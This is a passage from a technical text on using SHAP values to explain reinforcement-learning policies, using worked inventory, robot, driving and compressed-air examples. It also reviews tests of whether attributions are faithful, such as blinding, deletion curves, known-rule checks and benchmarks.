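The simple sum adds degrees to metres per second squared, and the heading error appears to dominate only because the steering numbers are larger. After standardisation, the gap ranks slightly above the heading error.

The standardised average can still understate a feature that matters mainly to one motor. If an Ant input contributes 0.8 standard deviations to one motor and nothing to the other seven, its importance is 0.1, half that of an input that contributes 0.2 to all eight. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives equal weight to a motor that hardly moves and one that drives the robot forward. Each motor's ranking is therefore worth publishing alongside the combined one.

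### Dependence plots and waterfall plots

A dependence plot keeps the sign of each SHAP value. It has one dot per state, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For stock on hand on the three quiet-season mornings, the dots are at (2, +1.67), (4, 0) and (6, −1.67). The SHAP value falls by 0.83 units for each extra unit in stock, whereas the policy orders a full unit less. The difference comes from the hybrid state (6, 6), which never occurred and in which the policy orders 0 because it cannot order −2. With conditional removal, all three dots would lie at zero, because the policy ordered 2 units every morning.

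When two dots share a feature value but have different SHAP values, the feature interacts with at least one other, provided that the SHAP values are exact and use marginal removal. The plot doesn't show which one. Colouring the dots by a second feature can reveal it, but the engineer has to guess which feature to try.

A waterfall plot explains one decision. It starts at the average output φ₀ and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches the actual output. For the order of 5 units in state (2, 3) with reference (5, 5), the bar for stock on hand goes from 0 to 3 and the bar for stock on order goes from 3 to 5.

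The order of the bars in a waterfall plot is only a matter of layout, although the bars look like successive steps in a calculation. The running totals between them need not match anything the policy does. In the earlier example of a shop that orders 10 units only if stock is low and the forecast is high, the plot would show 5 units after the first bar, even though the shop never orders 5 units.

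### Following a policy through an episode

Control engineers usually want to see a whole manoeuvre. Liessner and colleagues designed the RL-SHAP diagram for this purpose in 2021, in an early application of SHAP to continuous control. The diagram plots every feature along the route and colours each line by the feature's SHAP value at each point. Red shows where the feature raises the action, blue where it lowers it, and grey where it has little effect.

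Their policy controlled the speed of a simulated car on a single-lane road, using as little energy as possible while keeping to the speed limits. It had seven inputs: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, and the values and distances of the next two limits within 150 metres. Liessner and colleagues explained the policy's action, which ranged from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. They used states from a new test drive rather than random inputs, which could combine values in ways that never occurred in training. They built the SHAP explainer from the policy network and these states.

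Much of the diagram fits common sense. The speed line is red for the first 70 metres, while the car is still slow, and turns grey as the car approaches the speed limit. The distance to the next limit turns blue about 300 metres into the drive, where a lower limit is coming up. A high previous acceleration raises the next one, as expected when the reward penalises sudden changes in acceleration.

At 270 metres, shortly after the limit had risen to 33.3 m/s, the car accelerated at full power, which is an action of 1. The average action was 0.08, so the SHAP values had to sum to the difference, 0.92. The current speed limit contributed +1.45, and the other six features together contributed −0.53. Liessner and colleagues concluded that the car accelerated fully mainly because of the high limit. This is reasonable as a comparison with the average action, but the action cannot exceed 1, so a somewhat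 lower limit might have produced the same acceleration.

Liessner and colleagues had weaker grounds for inferring that the second upcoming speed limit seemed less important to the agent. They based this on its mostly grey lines, but the limit never changed twice within 150 metres during the test drive. The distance to the second limit therefore stayed at 150 throughout, and a feature that is constant across both the explained states and the background gets a SHAP value of zero however the policy uses it. The speed given for the second limit only repeated the speed given for the first. A drive with two speed signs close together would have been a fairer test.

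They checked the diagram only by comparing it with expert knowledge of driving. This can expose a bad policy, such as one that accelerates harder the faster the vehicle is already going. But agreement with expert knowledge is evidence only of plausibility.

Explanations that contradict intuition are also hard to interpret, because they may correctly describe a strange policy or may be wrong. In the 2019 traffic-signal study by Rizzo and colleagues, SHAP gave some insight into the policy, but Liessner and colleagues note that overfitting and unintuitive explanations remained a problem.

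#### Why a jump is not a change in importance

Engelhardt and colleagues plotted SHAP values step by step for Swimmer, a simulated robot that moves through a fluid by bending two joints. When a curve in such a plot jumps, it is tempting to conclude that the feature has suddenly become more important. A simplified motor rule shows why this can be wrong. Suppose the motor command is −0.6 times the joint angle, and the angle averages zero over the background:

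| Joint angle (radians) | SHAP value of the angle | Change in command if the angle increases by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.06 |

As the joint swings back and forth, the SHAP value of its angle rises and falls with it, passing through zero twice in every stroke. If the joint flicks from one side to the other, the SHAP value jumps, but the jump shows only that the joint has moved. The last column never changes, so the policy responds to the angle just as strongly in the middle of the stroke as at either end.

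An engineer can check whether the policy's response has changed by plotting the effect of a small change in the angle at each step. Averaging absolute SHAP values over complete strokes also removes the regular rise and fall, although a larger stroke would still increase the average.

### A controller for compressed air

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, used a wider range of plots and compared SHAP with other methods. They trained a controller for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory, which has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each of 30 kW. The controller observes the air pressure, a demand forecast and each compressor's current level, then sets new levels. In a simulation of one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's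 existing controller by keeping the pressure lower.

Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for 120 states, with 1,024 randomly sampled states as the background. They repeated the analysis for versions with one or three compressors and with forecasts of one, three or five steps of 5 seconds each. Pressure had the highest global importance in every version, generally followed by the first forecast value.

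In the dependence plots, low pressure raised the compressors' output and high pressure lowered it, in a nearly linear relationship. A high forecast also raised the output. Waterfall plots for nine combinations of low, normal or high pressure with low, medium or high demand showed the same pattern.

#### What the checks add

Bezold and colleagues checked these results in two other ways. One check used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and averaged their absolute values over 800 random states. Pressure again ranked first. The two rankings disagreed in the version with three compressors and three forecast steps, where the level of one compressor ranked above the first forecast value by SHAP but below it by gradient.

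Both rankings may be correct, because global importance depends on how much a feature varies and how strongly the policy responds to it, while a gradient measures only the strength of the response.

For the other check, Bezold and colleagues ran the controller directly. They held the pressure at one of five levels between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At lower pressures, the controller increased its output as the forecast rose. The increase was smooth with one compressor and came in steps with three, as the controller brought in additional machines. This is better evidence than the agreement between rankings because it shows the policy's actual response and doesn't depend on a background or a removal rule.

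#### What adding up the outputs hides

The finding that compressor levels play only a secondary role calls for more caution. Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of all the controller's outputs, so opposite effects on different compressors can cancel out, as they can for a robot's motors. A compressor's level could then get a SHAP value of zero even though it determines which compressor does the work.

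Bezold and colleagues say it is unclear whether the compressor levels really have little effect. Their reward penalises switching the fixed-speed compressor on and off too often, which gives the controller a reason to use the levels. Analysing each compressor separately would show whether the levels help to divide the load.

The bar lengths also need careful interpretation. Bezold and colleagues interpret a SHAP value of 0.374 for pressure in the one-compressor version as an increase of 0.374 in the normalised output. If this number comes from their bar chart of mean absolute values, it is the average size of pressure's contribution, whether it raises or lowers the output. The dependence plots show that high pressure lowers the output.

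The policy network also contains an LSTM, a memory component that lets earlier observations influence the current action. SHAP values for the current pressure, forecast and compressor levels leave out the contents of this memory. To include them, an engineer would have to treat the memory as another input or explain a whole sequence of observations.

Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for a controller trained for only five iterations. The level of compressor 1 ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure and the forecast. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only for a policy that has learned plausible control. But the SHAP values may be accurate, because a badly trained controller may well respond most to the wrong input, and an engineer would want an explanation to show that.

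### Inventory policies with readable parts

The inventory policy in the running example has only two inputs, but a realistic one may track every outstanding order separately. Suppose stock on hand is 3 units lower than usual and each of three outstanding orders is 1 unit larger than usual. A base-stock policy then gives stock on hand a SHAP value of +3 and each outstanding order −1. A bar chart would rank stock on hand first, although the outstanding orders together have just as much effect. Adding up the outstanding orders' SHAP values before taking the absolute value gives a fairer comparison.

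Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, faced this situation in a simulated supply chain. A retailer buys from a supplier, which buys from a manufacturer with unlimited materials. The policy observes the three current stocks and the last ten orders placed at each stage, 33 numbers in all, and chooses three new order quantities. The reward is sales revenue minus the costs of holding and ordering stock.

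Siems and colleagues avoided the need for a separate explanation by making the policy a neural additive model. Such a model passes each feature through its own small neural network and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\beta+\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i(x_i)$$

Each function $f_i$ depends on one feature, so a manager can plot it as a curve and read off that feature's contribution to the order. The base-stock policy has this form if the shop treats a negative result as zero. Its constant β is 10, and its two curves are straight lines with slope −1, one for the stock on hand and one for the stock on order.

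In an additive model, learning a feature's value changes the expected output by the same amount whichever other features are already known. Its SHAP value with marginal removal is therefore

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\left[f_i(X_i)\right]$$

The curve is therefore an exact dependence plot, apart from a vertical shift. Computing the SHAP values requires no sampling of coalitions, and there are no interactions that they could fail to show.

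#### What the additive policy revealed

Siems and colleagues trained each kind of policy 20 times and ranked the additive policy's features by the average size of their contributions. The retailer's order depended most on its own stock and its supplier's stock, which makes sense because the supplier can only deliver what it has. The supplier's order depended most on the manufacturer's stock, and its own stock mattered little. For the manufacturer, current stocks were almost irrelevant and recent orders mattered most, probably because they indicate how much is still on its way.

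Costs and demand forecasts do not appear in this ranking because they are not among the policy's inputs. Costs influenced the policy during training through the reward, but an order cannot be attributed to them using a curve or a SHAP value.

Adding 50 to one curve and subtracting 50 from β leaves every order unchanged but makes that feature's contributions look much larger, which can distort the ranking. Shifting each curve so that it averages zero over the recorded states before comparing contributions avoids this problem. The SHAP formula above does this automatically.

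The curves also showed that a large order by the retailer in the previous step increased its next order, up to a point, while a large order seven steps earlier at another stage reduced it. Siems and colleagues suggest that the first effect reflects a backlog of unmet demand and that the second prevents overstocking, but the curves don't establish these reasons. Siems and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether the policy followed stock thresholds, a schedule or some other rule, even though they could see every contribution exactly.

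#### The price of additivity

Over the 60-step episodes used in training, the additive policy earned an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 793, compared with 730 for an ordinary network. When Siems and colleagues tested the same policies in episodes of up to 420 steps, the ordinary network stayed profitable but the additive policy did not.

They suggest that stable long-term control may require interactions between features, which an additive policy cannot represent, but they call this speculative. Another experiment offers some support, though it used only five training runs of each policy. When they retrained both policies on simulations that included a sudden rise in demand, the additive policy earned only 321 under normal demand, compared with 606 for the ordinary network. Both earned less than they had without the retraining.

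A shop that needs to combine conditions, such as low stock and a coming promotion, may therefore have to use a network with interactions and accept a less complete explanation. If the additive policy performs well enough over the required period, its curves are preferable to SHAP values for an opaque network because they describe the policy exactly, and a manager can read the effect of changing one input from its curve.

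#### Building in the base-stock rule

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, make a different compromise. Their policy for the online retailer Alibaba uses an opaque neural network but places it inside a base-stock rule:

$$\text{order}=\max\bigl(0,\ \mu(I,x)-\text{total stock}\bigr)$$

Here *I* describes the stock on hand and in transit, *x* contains information such as forecasts, promotions and delivery times, and the network μ calculates the level to which the policy should raise total stock. In the version Alibaba adopted, the network calculates this target as a weighted sum of four measures of past and forecast demand, plus a constant.

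By October 2025 the policy handled replenishment for all products Alibaba itself sold on its Tmall platform, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba compared the policy's actual results for April 2025 with a simulation of the previous method. Under the policy, imported goods spent about one day less in stock and domestic goods two days less, with no noticeable change in how often products sold out.

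Xie and colleagues did not use SHAP, but their policy's structure would make a SHAP explanation easier to read. Suppose a promotion raises the target from 10 to 14 units when 2 units are on hand and 3 are on order. The policy orders 14 − 5 = 9 units. The formula already accounts for the 5 existing units, so SHAP would only have to explain the 4-unit increase in the target.

But the network also receives the stock levels, so it can in principle learn to undo the built-in rule, as Xie and colleagues point out. If it set the target to 10 plus the total stock, the policy would order 10 units regardless of how much was already there. An engineer can check for this by computing SHAP values for the target itself. If the stock levels have large values, the simple reading of the formula is misleading.

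### Fitting a readable policy to an opaque one

An engineer can fit a simpler policy to a trained network's behaviour and study that policy instead. The simpler policy can mislead, as in the earlier inventory example, where a tree fitted to two orders matched the log perfectly but gave the wrong sign for stock on hand. Two recent methods combine this approach with SHAP values.

Both build on SILVER, a framework that Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025 for tasks with few features and only two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend it to two Atari games, MsPacman with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. Their method has six steps:

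1. Compress the game images into 16 numbers and record 1,000 episodes.
2. Compute the 16 SHAP values for each recorded state and treat them as a point in 16-dimensional space.
3. Use k-means to divide the points into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. For each pair of clusters, find the state whose point is most nearly halfway between the two centres.
5. Ask the original policy which action it takes in each of these boundary states.
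6. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the results.

The fifth step is new. The original SILVER inferred the action from the nearest clusters, which is ambiguous when a state lies close to several of them.

Querying the policy ensures that the labels are correct, but the method chooses states on the doubtful assumption that states with similar SHAP values lead to the same action. If they don't, a point halfway between two clusters may be far from any state in which the policy switches actions. The method also leaves very little training data. MsPacman has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so its readable policy learns from only 36 boundary states. The one for RoadRunner learns from 153.

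Qian and Zhao measure fidelity as the percentage of states in which the readable policy and the original choose the same action. In MsPacman, one logistic regression had 82.9% fidelity but played much worse than the original policy. In RoadRunner, a decision tree had only 54.7% fidelity but played slightly better than the original. The tree may be useful for playing the game, but it explains the original policy poorly because the two disagree in almost half of all states.

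#### ReShap

*ReShap* drops the search for boundary states and fits the readable policy to all the recorded states and actions. The SHAP values no longer influence the fit and serve only to describe which features the original policy uses. The tests cover the same two games and LunarLander, with policies from three training algorithms: PPO, DQN and A2C. The table shows the return of each readable policy as a percentage of the original's:

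| Task and original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

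Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number, which is only a label, as in the earlier driving example. In LunarLander, its errors add up until the spacecraft crashes.

The results for the DQN policy in LunarLander show again that a policy with higher fidelity can earn a lower return. The decision tree agreed with the original in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, but one wrong engine command near the ground can matter more than a hundred harmless ones higher up. *ReShap* therefore treats return as the main measure. This makes sense for choosing a replacement but not for explaining the original, because a readable policy that earns 198.4% of the original's return must be doing something different.

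Perfect agreement can also be meaningless. The A2C policy for each of the two Atari games took the same action at every recorded step, so any readable policy could match it by always choosing that action. *ReShap* treats these results as uninformative. A fidelity score is easier to judge next to the score for always choosing the most common action. If a policy does nothing in 75% of states, a tree with 78% fidelity is only three percentage points better than always predicting that the policy will do nothing.

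The features limit what a reader can learn from either method. In LunarLander they are physical quantities, and vertical speed had the highest global importance for all three policies. The decision tree for the PPO policy also tests vertical speed first, so a reader can see that it largely determines when the main engine fires. In the Atari games, the 16 compressed features have no such meaning. A rule such as "if feature 13 is at most 0.81" is easy to follow, but it doesn't refer to a ghost, a wall or anything else on the screen.

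*ReShap* also includes a study in which 50 people used a decision tree for MsPacman to work out the next action and then rated their trust in the tree. The study tests whether people can follow the tree, but doesn't test whether it matches the original policy.

*ReShap* also prints its trees cut down to three levels of decisions to make them legible, but reports fidelity and return for the full trees. A short tree could disagree with the original policy much more often, so an engineer who intends to rely on one has to measure its fidelity and return separately.

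## Testing whether attributions are faithful to the policy

To test whether SHAP values are faithful to a policy, an engineer has to derive a prediction from them and check it by running the policy. The engineer cannot give them a fidelity score, as with a decision tree, because SHAP values do not choose actions. In 2024, Engelhardt and colleagues tested the prediction that hiding a feature with high global importance should lower the return more than hiding one with low importance.

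### Blinding a policy to one feature

They used the same six simulated control tasks as in their study of background data, with one trained policy per task. The experiment had five steps:

1. Run the policy for ten episodes and take 1,000 background states from them.
2. Compute KernelSHAP values for 1,000 states drawn at random from ten other episodes.
3. Calculate each feature's global importance, standardised across the action dimensions.
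4. Fix one feature at its average over the explained states, run the policy for 100 episodes and record the average return.
5. Repeat step 4 for every feature and correlate the returns with the importances.

Cheng and colleagues describe this kind of test as common in reinforcement learning. Researchers also run the reverse test, removing the features marked as unimportant and expecting the return to change little.

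| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation of importance with blinded return | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 279 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 | 0.1% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 | 47% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 | 31% |

A negative correlation supports the prediction, because hiding more important features then leaves a lower return. The correlation is strong for LunarLander and Swimmer, but the more complex robots show many exceptions, in which hiding a feature of low importance did more damage than hiding one of high importance. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the exceptions where a low-importance feature proved essential, and saw that the robot fell over or that the episode ended early because the robot entered a state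 the simulator classifies as unhealthy.

The correlations are also imprecise, because each is computed from only 8 to 27 features. Treating the features as independent data points gives a rough 95% interval of −0.97 to −0.30 for LunarLander and −0.81 to −0.07 for HalfCheetah.

#### Why the prediction failed for Hopper

Hopper is a one-legged robot that falls easily. Hiding any one of its 11 features cut the return drastically and by almost the same amount, so there were almost no differences in return for feature importance to predict. Hiding one feature may change the motor commands much more than hiding another, but if even the smaller change topples the robot, both episodes end early with similar returns.

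Engelhardt and colleagues then asked whether hopping itself requires all 11 features or whether only this policy needed them. They trained new policies from scratch, each with one feature set to zero throughout training and evaluation. For eight of the features, the new policy achieved a return of about 3,000 or more. The exceptions were the torso angle, the thigh angle, and the foot's angular velocity. None of the new policies matched the original's return of 3,660.

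The task can therefore be done without most of the features, even though the original policy depended on them. The retrained policies are useful for designing a cheaper robot with fewer sensors, and the blinded policy for predicting what happens when a sensor fails in service. The original SHAP values do not describe the retrained policies or their returns, and their correlation with those returns was only 0.21.

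#### Two outcomes behind one average

Swimmer usually performed very consistently with a feature hidden, but hiding the angle of its front tip made episodes either very good or very bad. To swim, the robot has to move its rear joint to the side opposite the tip. The policy still received the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so it does not show which side the tip is on. The robot swam well when the policy happened to move the rear joint the right way, and otherwise came to a standstill.

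The average return falls between these two outcomes and matches neither, so anyone who publishes a blinding test should plot each episode's return.

#### Hiding several features together

Hiding several individually harmless features together often made the policy break down completely. An engineer who wants to remove four sensors therefore has to test the policy without all four, because neither the SHAP ranking nor the single-feature tests show whether the combination is safe to remove.

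### Limits of the blinding test

The experiment explained the policy's actions but measured its return, and the two can come apart even when the SHAP values are exact. The inventory policy shows how. Take the quiet season again, with 2 units sold a day and a lorry every third night that brings everything the shop ordered before that day. Both features average 4, and both have a global importance of 1.11. This is what happens when the engineer hides each one in turn:

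| Policy | Morning states once the pattern repeats | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | (6, 2), (4, 4), (2, 6) | none |
| Stock on hand fixed at 4 | (6, 0), (4, 6), (2, 6) | none |
| Stock on order fixed at 4 | a 21-day cycle, with 0 to 10 units on hand | 4 of every 42 units |

When the stock on hand is hidden from the policy, the policy orders 6 units every three days, which happens to equal demand. When the stock on order is hidden, it reorders goods already on their way, then stops ordering for days, and the shop runs out. The SHAP values correctly give both features equal influence on the order, but only hiding the stock on order makes the shop lose sales.

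The result also depends on demand being steady. If no customers came for one day, the policy without the shelf reading would keep 2 surplus units on the shelf permanently. A blinding test run under steady conditions can therefore fail to show that a sensor is essential.

A fairer test of these SHAP values would measure the change in the action. Fixing the stock on hand at 4 on the three recorded mornings changes the orders from 2 each morning to 4, 2 and 0, an average change of 1.33 units. Fixing the stock on order instead changes them to 0, 2 and 4, also an average change of 1.33 units. The two features have equal effects, in agreement with their SHAP values.

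Fixing a feature at its average can also create off-manifold states. In this example, the blinded policy receives (4, 2) and (4, 6), which total 6 and 10, although every recorded total was 8. If the policy is a neural network, the return then partly measures how the network behaves in states it never learned to handle. Errors also accumulate, because each wrong action leads to a state that the original policy might never have reached.

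*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this objection in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of changing the inputs, within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Most blinding tests fail the second condition. The retrained Hopper policies meet it, but they are different policies from the originals. An engineer could instead hide features at random while training the original policy, so that its training covers missing sensors.

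A low correlation between importance and blinded return therefore does not prove that the attributions are unfaithful. Unfaithful attributions can also produce a high correlation, because global importance uses absolute values, and reversing every sign in an explanation would leave the correlation unchanged.

#### Testing signs separately

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested the size and sign of SHAP attributions separately, for 116 internal features of a language model. The experimenters artificially changed each feature and compared the effect with the feature's attribution. With a linear model, the correlation was 0.26 for size but −0.05 for sign, which is indistinguishable from zero. The linear model's own weights did better on sign, with a correlation of 0.41.

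One possible reason is the effect seen earlier with the swinging joint, where the SHAP value changes sign when the feature crosses its average even though the model's response to the feature stays the same. The result comes from language software and may not carry over to controllers.

For a policy, the sign test has to match what a SHAP value measures, which is the effect of a feature having its actual value instead of its reference value. In state (2, 3) with reference (5, 5), stock on hand has a SHAP value of +3, so replacing the 2 with the reference value of 5 should reduce the order. It does, from 5 units to 2. Adding one unit of stock would instead test the response to a small change, which the SHAP value doesn't measure. Interactions can make an accurate SHAP value fail the sign test, so a failure is a reason to examine the pair of features but doesn't prove that the value is wrong.

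### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves apply the same idea to a single decision. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which explains image models, uses the standard procedure. For deletion, the analyst starts from the actual input, replaces features with reference values from the most to the least important, and records the output after each step. For insertion, the analyst starts from the reference values and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, so a good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

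In the inventory example, the policy orders 5 units in state (2, 3) and none at the reference (5, 5). SHAP ranks stock on hand first:

| Order of features | Units ordered during deletion | Deletion area | Units ordered during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stock on hand, then stock on order | 5, 2, 0 | 2.25 | 0, 3, 5 | 2.75 |
| stock on order, then stock on hand | 5, 3, 0 | 2.75 | 0, 2, 5 | 2.25 |

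Each area is calculated under straight lines joining the points, with the whole sequence scaled to a width of 1. The SHAP ranking does better on both measures because its deletion area is smaller and its insertion area is larger.

For discrete actions, the analyst can plot the probability of the chosen action. A motor command can be positive or negative, and removing a feature can push it either way. Plotting the absolute change from the original command avoids treating a feature as important merely because removing it lowers the number.

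These curves test only the ranking, so attributions of 4.9 and 0.1 would give the same areas as the exact values of 3 and 2. The curves also depend on the reference state and, like the loan test described earlier, favour marginal SHAP values. A sum check adds nothing to this evidence because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, any method designed to make the attributions add up passes it automatically.

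#### When two tests prefer opposite explanations

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) deals with cases where two measures of faithfulness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls when the analyst removes the important features, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls when the analyst keeps only those features. High comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score both count as signs of faithfulness.

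A braking policy shows how they can conflict. Suppose a car brakes when at least one of its two sensors, a camera and a radar, detects an obstacle. It brakes at full force (1) at high speed and at half force (0.5) at low speed. Both sensors now report an obstacle and the car is going fast. In the reference state, there is no obstacle and the speed is low.

| Feature named as most important | Braking force without it | Braking force with it alone |
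|---|---|---|
| speed | 0.5 | 0 |
| camera | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing the speed input weakens the braking, while removing the camera changes nothing because the radar still works. The explanation that names speed therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness. The explanation that names the camera scores higher on sufficiency, because the camera alone produces half the braking force and speed alone produces none. The exact SHAP values are one third each for speed, camera and radar, so they do not rank either explanation above the other. An engineer has to decide whether to measure the effect of losing an input or of relying on it alone.

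### Policies whose rule is known

The most direct check is to explain a policy for which the right answer is available in advance, such as the base-stock policy. The engineer runs the same software with the same settings as for the real policy and compares the output with these values, all for marginal removal:

| State and background | Exact values for stock on hand and stock on order | Fault that the check can reveal |
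|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) against (5, 5) | +3 and +2 | features swapped or signs reversed |
| (2, 3) against (8, 8) | +2.5 and +2.5 | a straight-line approximation, such as DeepSHAP's 2.7 and 2.3 |
| (2, 3) against (0, 0) and (10, 10) | +0.25 and −0.25 | averaging the background into one state, which gives +3 and +2 |
| (2, 6) against (2, 6) and (6, 2) | +1.5 and −1.5 | conditional removal by mistake, which gives 0 and 0 |
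| any of these, with the shop's temperature as an unused third input | 0 for the temperature | credit given to an input that the policy ignores |

The first row alone would be a poor test because the policy behaves linearly there, and even a crude method gets it right. The set should also include a rule that people would not expect, such as the policy that orders more when the shop is already full, because a method that only produced sensible-looking explanations would get it wrong. The exact values for that policy, shown in the fourth row, are −1.5 and +1.5.

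To test whether KernelSHAP samples enough coalitions for a robot with 27 inputs, one can use a rule that orders 27 units only when 27 separate conditions, one per input, all hold. If none holds in the reference state and all hold in the state being explained, the exact value for each condition is 1 unit, so any differences between the estimated values are estimation error. A two-input rule is too small for this test, and a linear rule is unsuitable even with more inputs, because the regression can fit it perfectly from a few dozen well-chosen coalitions.

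An engineer can also train a neural network to follow the base-stock rule and explain the network. The network will not copy the rule perfectly, but if its order is within ε units of the rule's in every state that the calculation uses, then every coalition value is within ε as well. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so its error is at most 2ε. A SHAP value is an average of marginal contributions, so the same limit applies. With ε = 0.1, the error can be at most 0.2, so a SHAP value of 3.5 where the rule gives 3 means that the software or its settings are at fault. The engineer has to check ε on the hybrid states too, since a network can match the rule perfectly on the recorded mornings and differ from it elsewhere.

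Passing these checks shows that the procedure works on simple rules, but a walking robot's policy may contain sharp bends and interactions that those rules lack. The comparison is also valid only if the policy really follows the known rule, so a game's optimal rule is the wrong standard for an agent that plays the game badly.

### Randomised weights

Another check replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputes the attributions. If they hardly change, they cannot depend much on what the policy learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes work from 2018 in which some methods for explaining image models gave similar explanations for a trained and a randomised model.

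Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, used a version of this check on policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. The policies choose one customer at a time, subject to constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi altered the data for the customer with the highest attribution and counted how often the policy then chose a different action. He did the same for copies of the policies with random weights:

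| Type of network | Changed actions, trained | Changed actions, random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 47% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | 4.2 |
| Graph network with specialised sub-networks | 47% | 14% | 3.5 |

The trained policies look almost equally well explained in the first column. The second column shows that the attention network's architecture makes its actions sensitive to the highlighted customer even without training. Afifi used gradients for this table, so the numbers do not apply to SHAP.

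Exact SHAP values with marginal removal depend only on the policy's outputs, which nearly always change when its weights are randomized. These values will therefore usually pass the weight-randomization check, so passing is weak evidence that they are faithful. Faithful attributions can also rank the inputs similarly for the trained and randomized networks. For example, if one input ranges from 0 to 1,000 and the others from 0 to 1, that input may dominate both networks.

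### Stability

Many evaluations also check whether the explanation stays similar when the state changes slightly. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures this by dividing the percentage change in the attributions by the percentage change in the state and taking the largest ratio among nearby states. Lower scores count as better.

The measure can give very different scores to correct explanations of the same linear response. With reference (5, 5), the base-stock policy responds in the same way throughout this table:

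| Change of state | SHAP value of stock on hand | Change in SHAP value | Change in stock on hand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) to (1, 3) | 3 to 4 | 33% | 50% | 0.67 |
| (4, 3) to (3, 3) | 1 to 2 | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The second explanation appears six times less stable only because its SHAP value starts closer to zero. If the stock on hand starts at exactly 5, its SHAP value is zero and the percentage change is undefined. Measuring the absolute change instead avoids this problem.

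A policy may change its action abruptly, as when a car starts to brake at a certain distance from an obstacle, and a faithful explanation must then change abruptly too. Conversely, an explanation that gives the same numbers in every state is perfectly stable but contains no information about the policy.

Afifi measured a different kind of stability by training four copies of each policy from different random starting points. The same customer had the highest attribution in only about half of the comparisons between copies. The dominant type of constraint was the same in 63% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the policy. Such results show which findings are likely to survive retraining, but not which explanation is wrong, because the copies are different policies and may have learned to use different information.

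### Agreement across backgrounds and removal rules

An engineer can recompute the SHAP values with a new sample of background states, then with states from another source, then with another removal rule. Two random samples from the same rollouts should give nearly the same values, so a large difference means that the samples are too small. Differences between sources, such as seasons, or between removal rules can be correct because changing either one changes the quantity being computed, as the earlier examples showed.

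The useful result is a list of conclusions that hold in every comparison the engineer cares about. A sensor's top ranking is more trustworthy if it holds with every plausible background than if it holds only when the background is data from the busy season. But the explanations can also agree because they share an error, such as explaining the wrong output.

Different attribution methods can pass the same test while crediting different features. In Afifi's experiment, three methods were almost equally good at finding a customer whose alteration changed the action, with average success rates that differed by no more than 2 percentage points. For the attention network, gradients gave about 60% of the credit to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery times.

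### Benchmarks for reinforcement learning

Benchmarks run several explanation methods on the same policies and score them with the same measures. *XRL-Bench* was an early benchmark for reinforcement learning. It compares seven methods on four tasks with numerical inputs, and five of those methods on two Atari games. Two of its measures replace features with a fixed value such as zero and record how often the policy keeps its action. Two others add a little random noise to the features and record how much the output changes.

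One of the methods, TabularSHAP, was new. It computes SHAP values for decision trees fitted to the policy's actions. These are some of the results for Cart Pole, in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart:

| Method | Same action, important features masked (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant features masked (higher is better) | Change from noise in important features (higher is better) | Change from noise in unimportant features (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
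|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |

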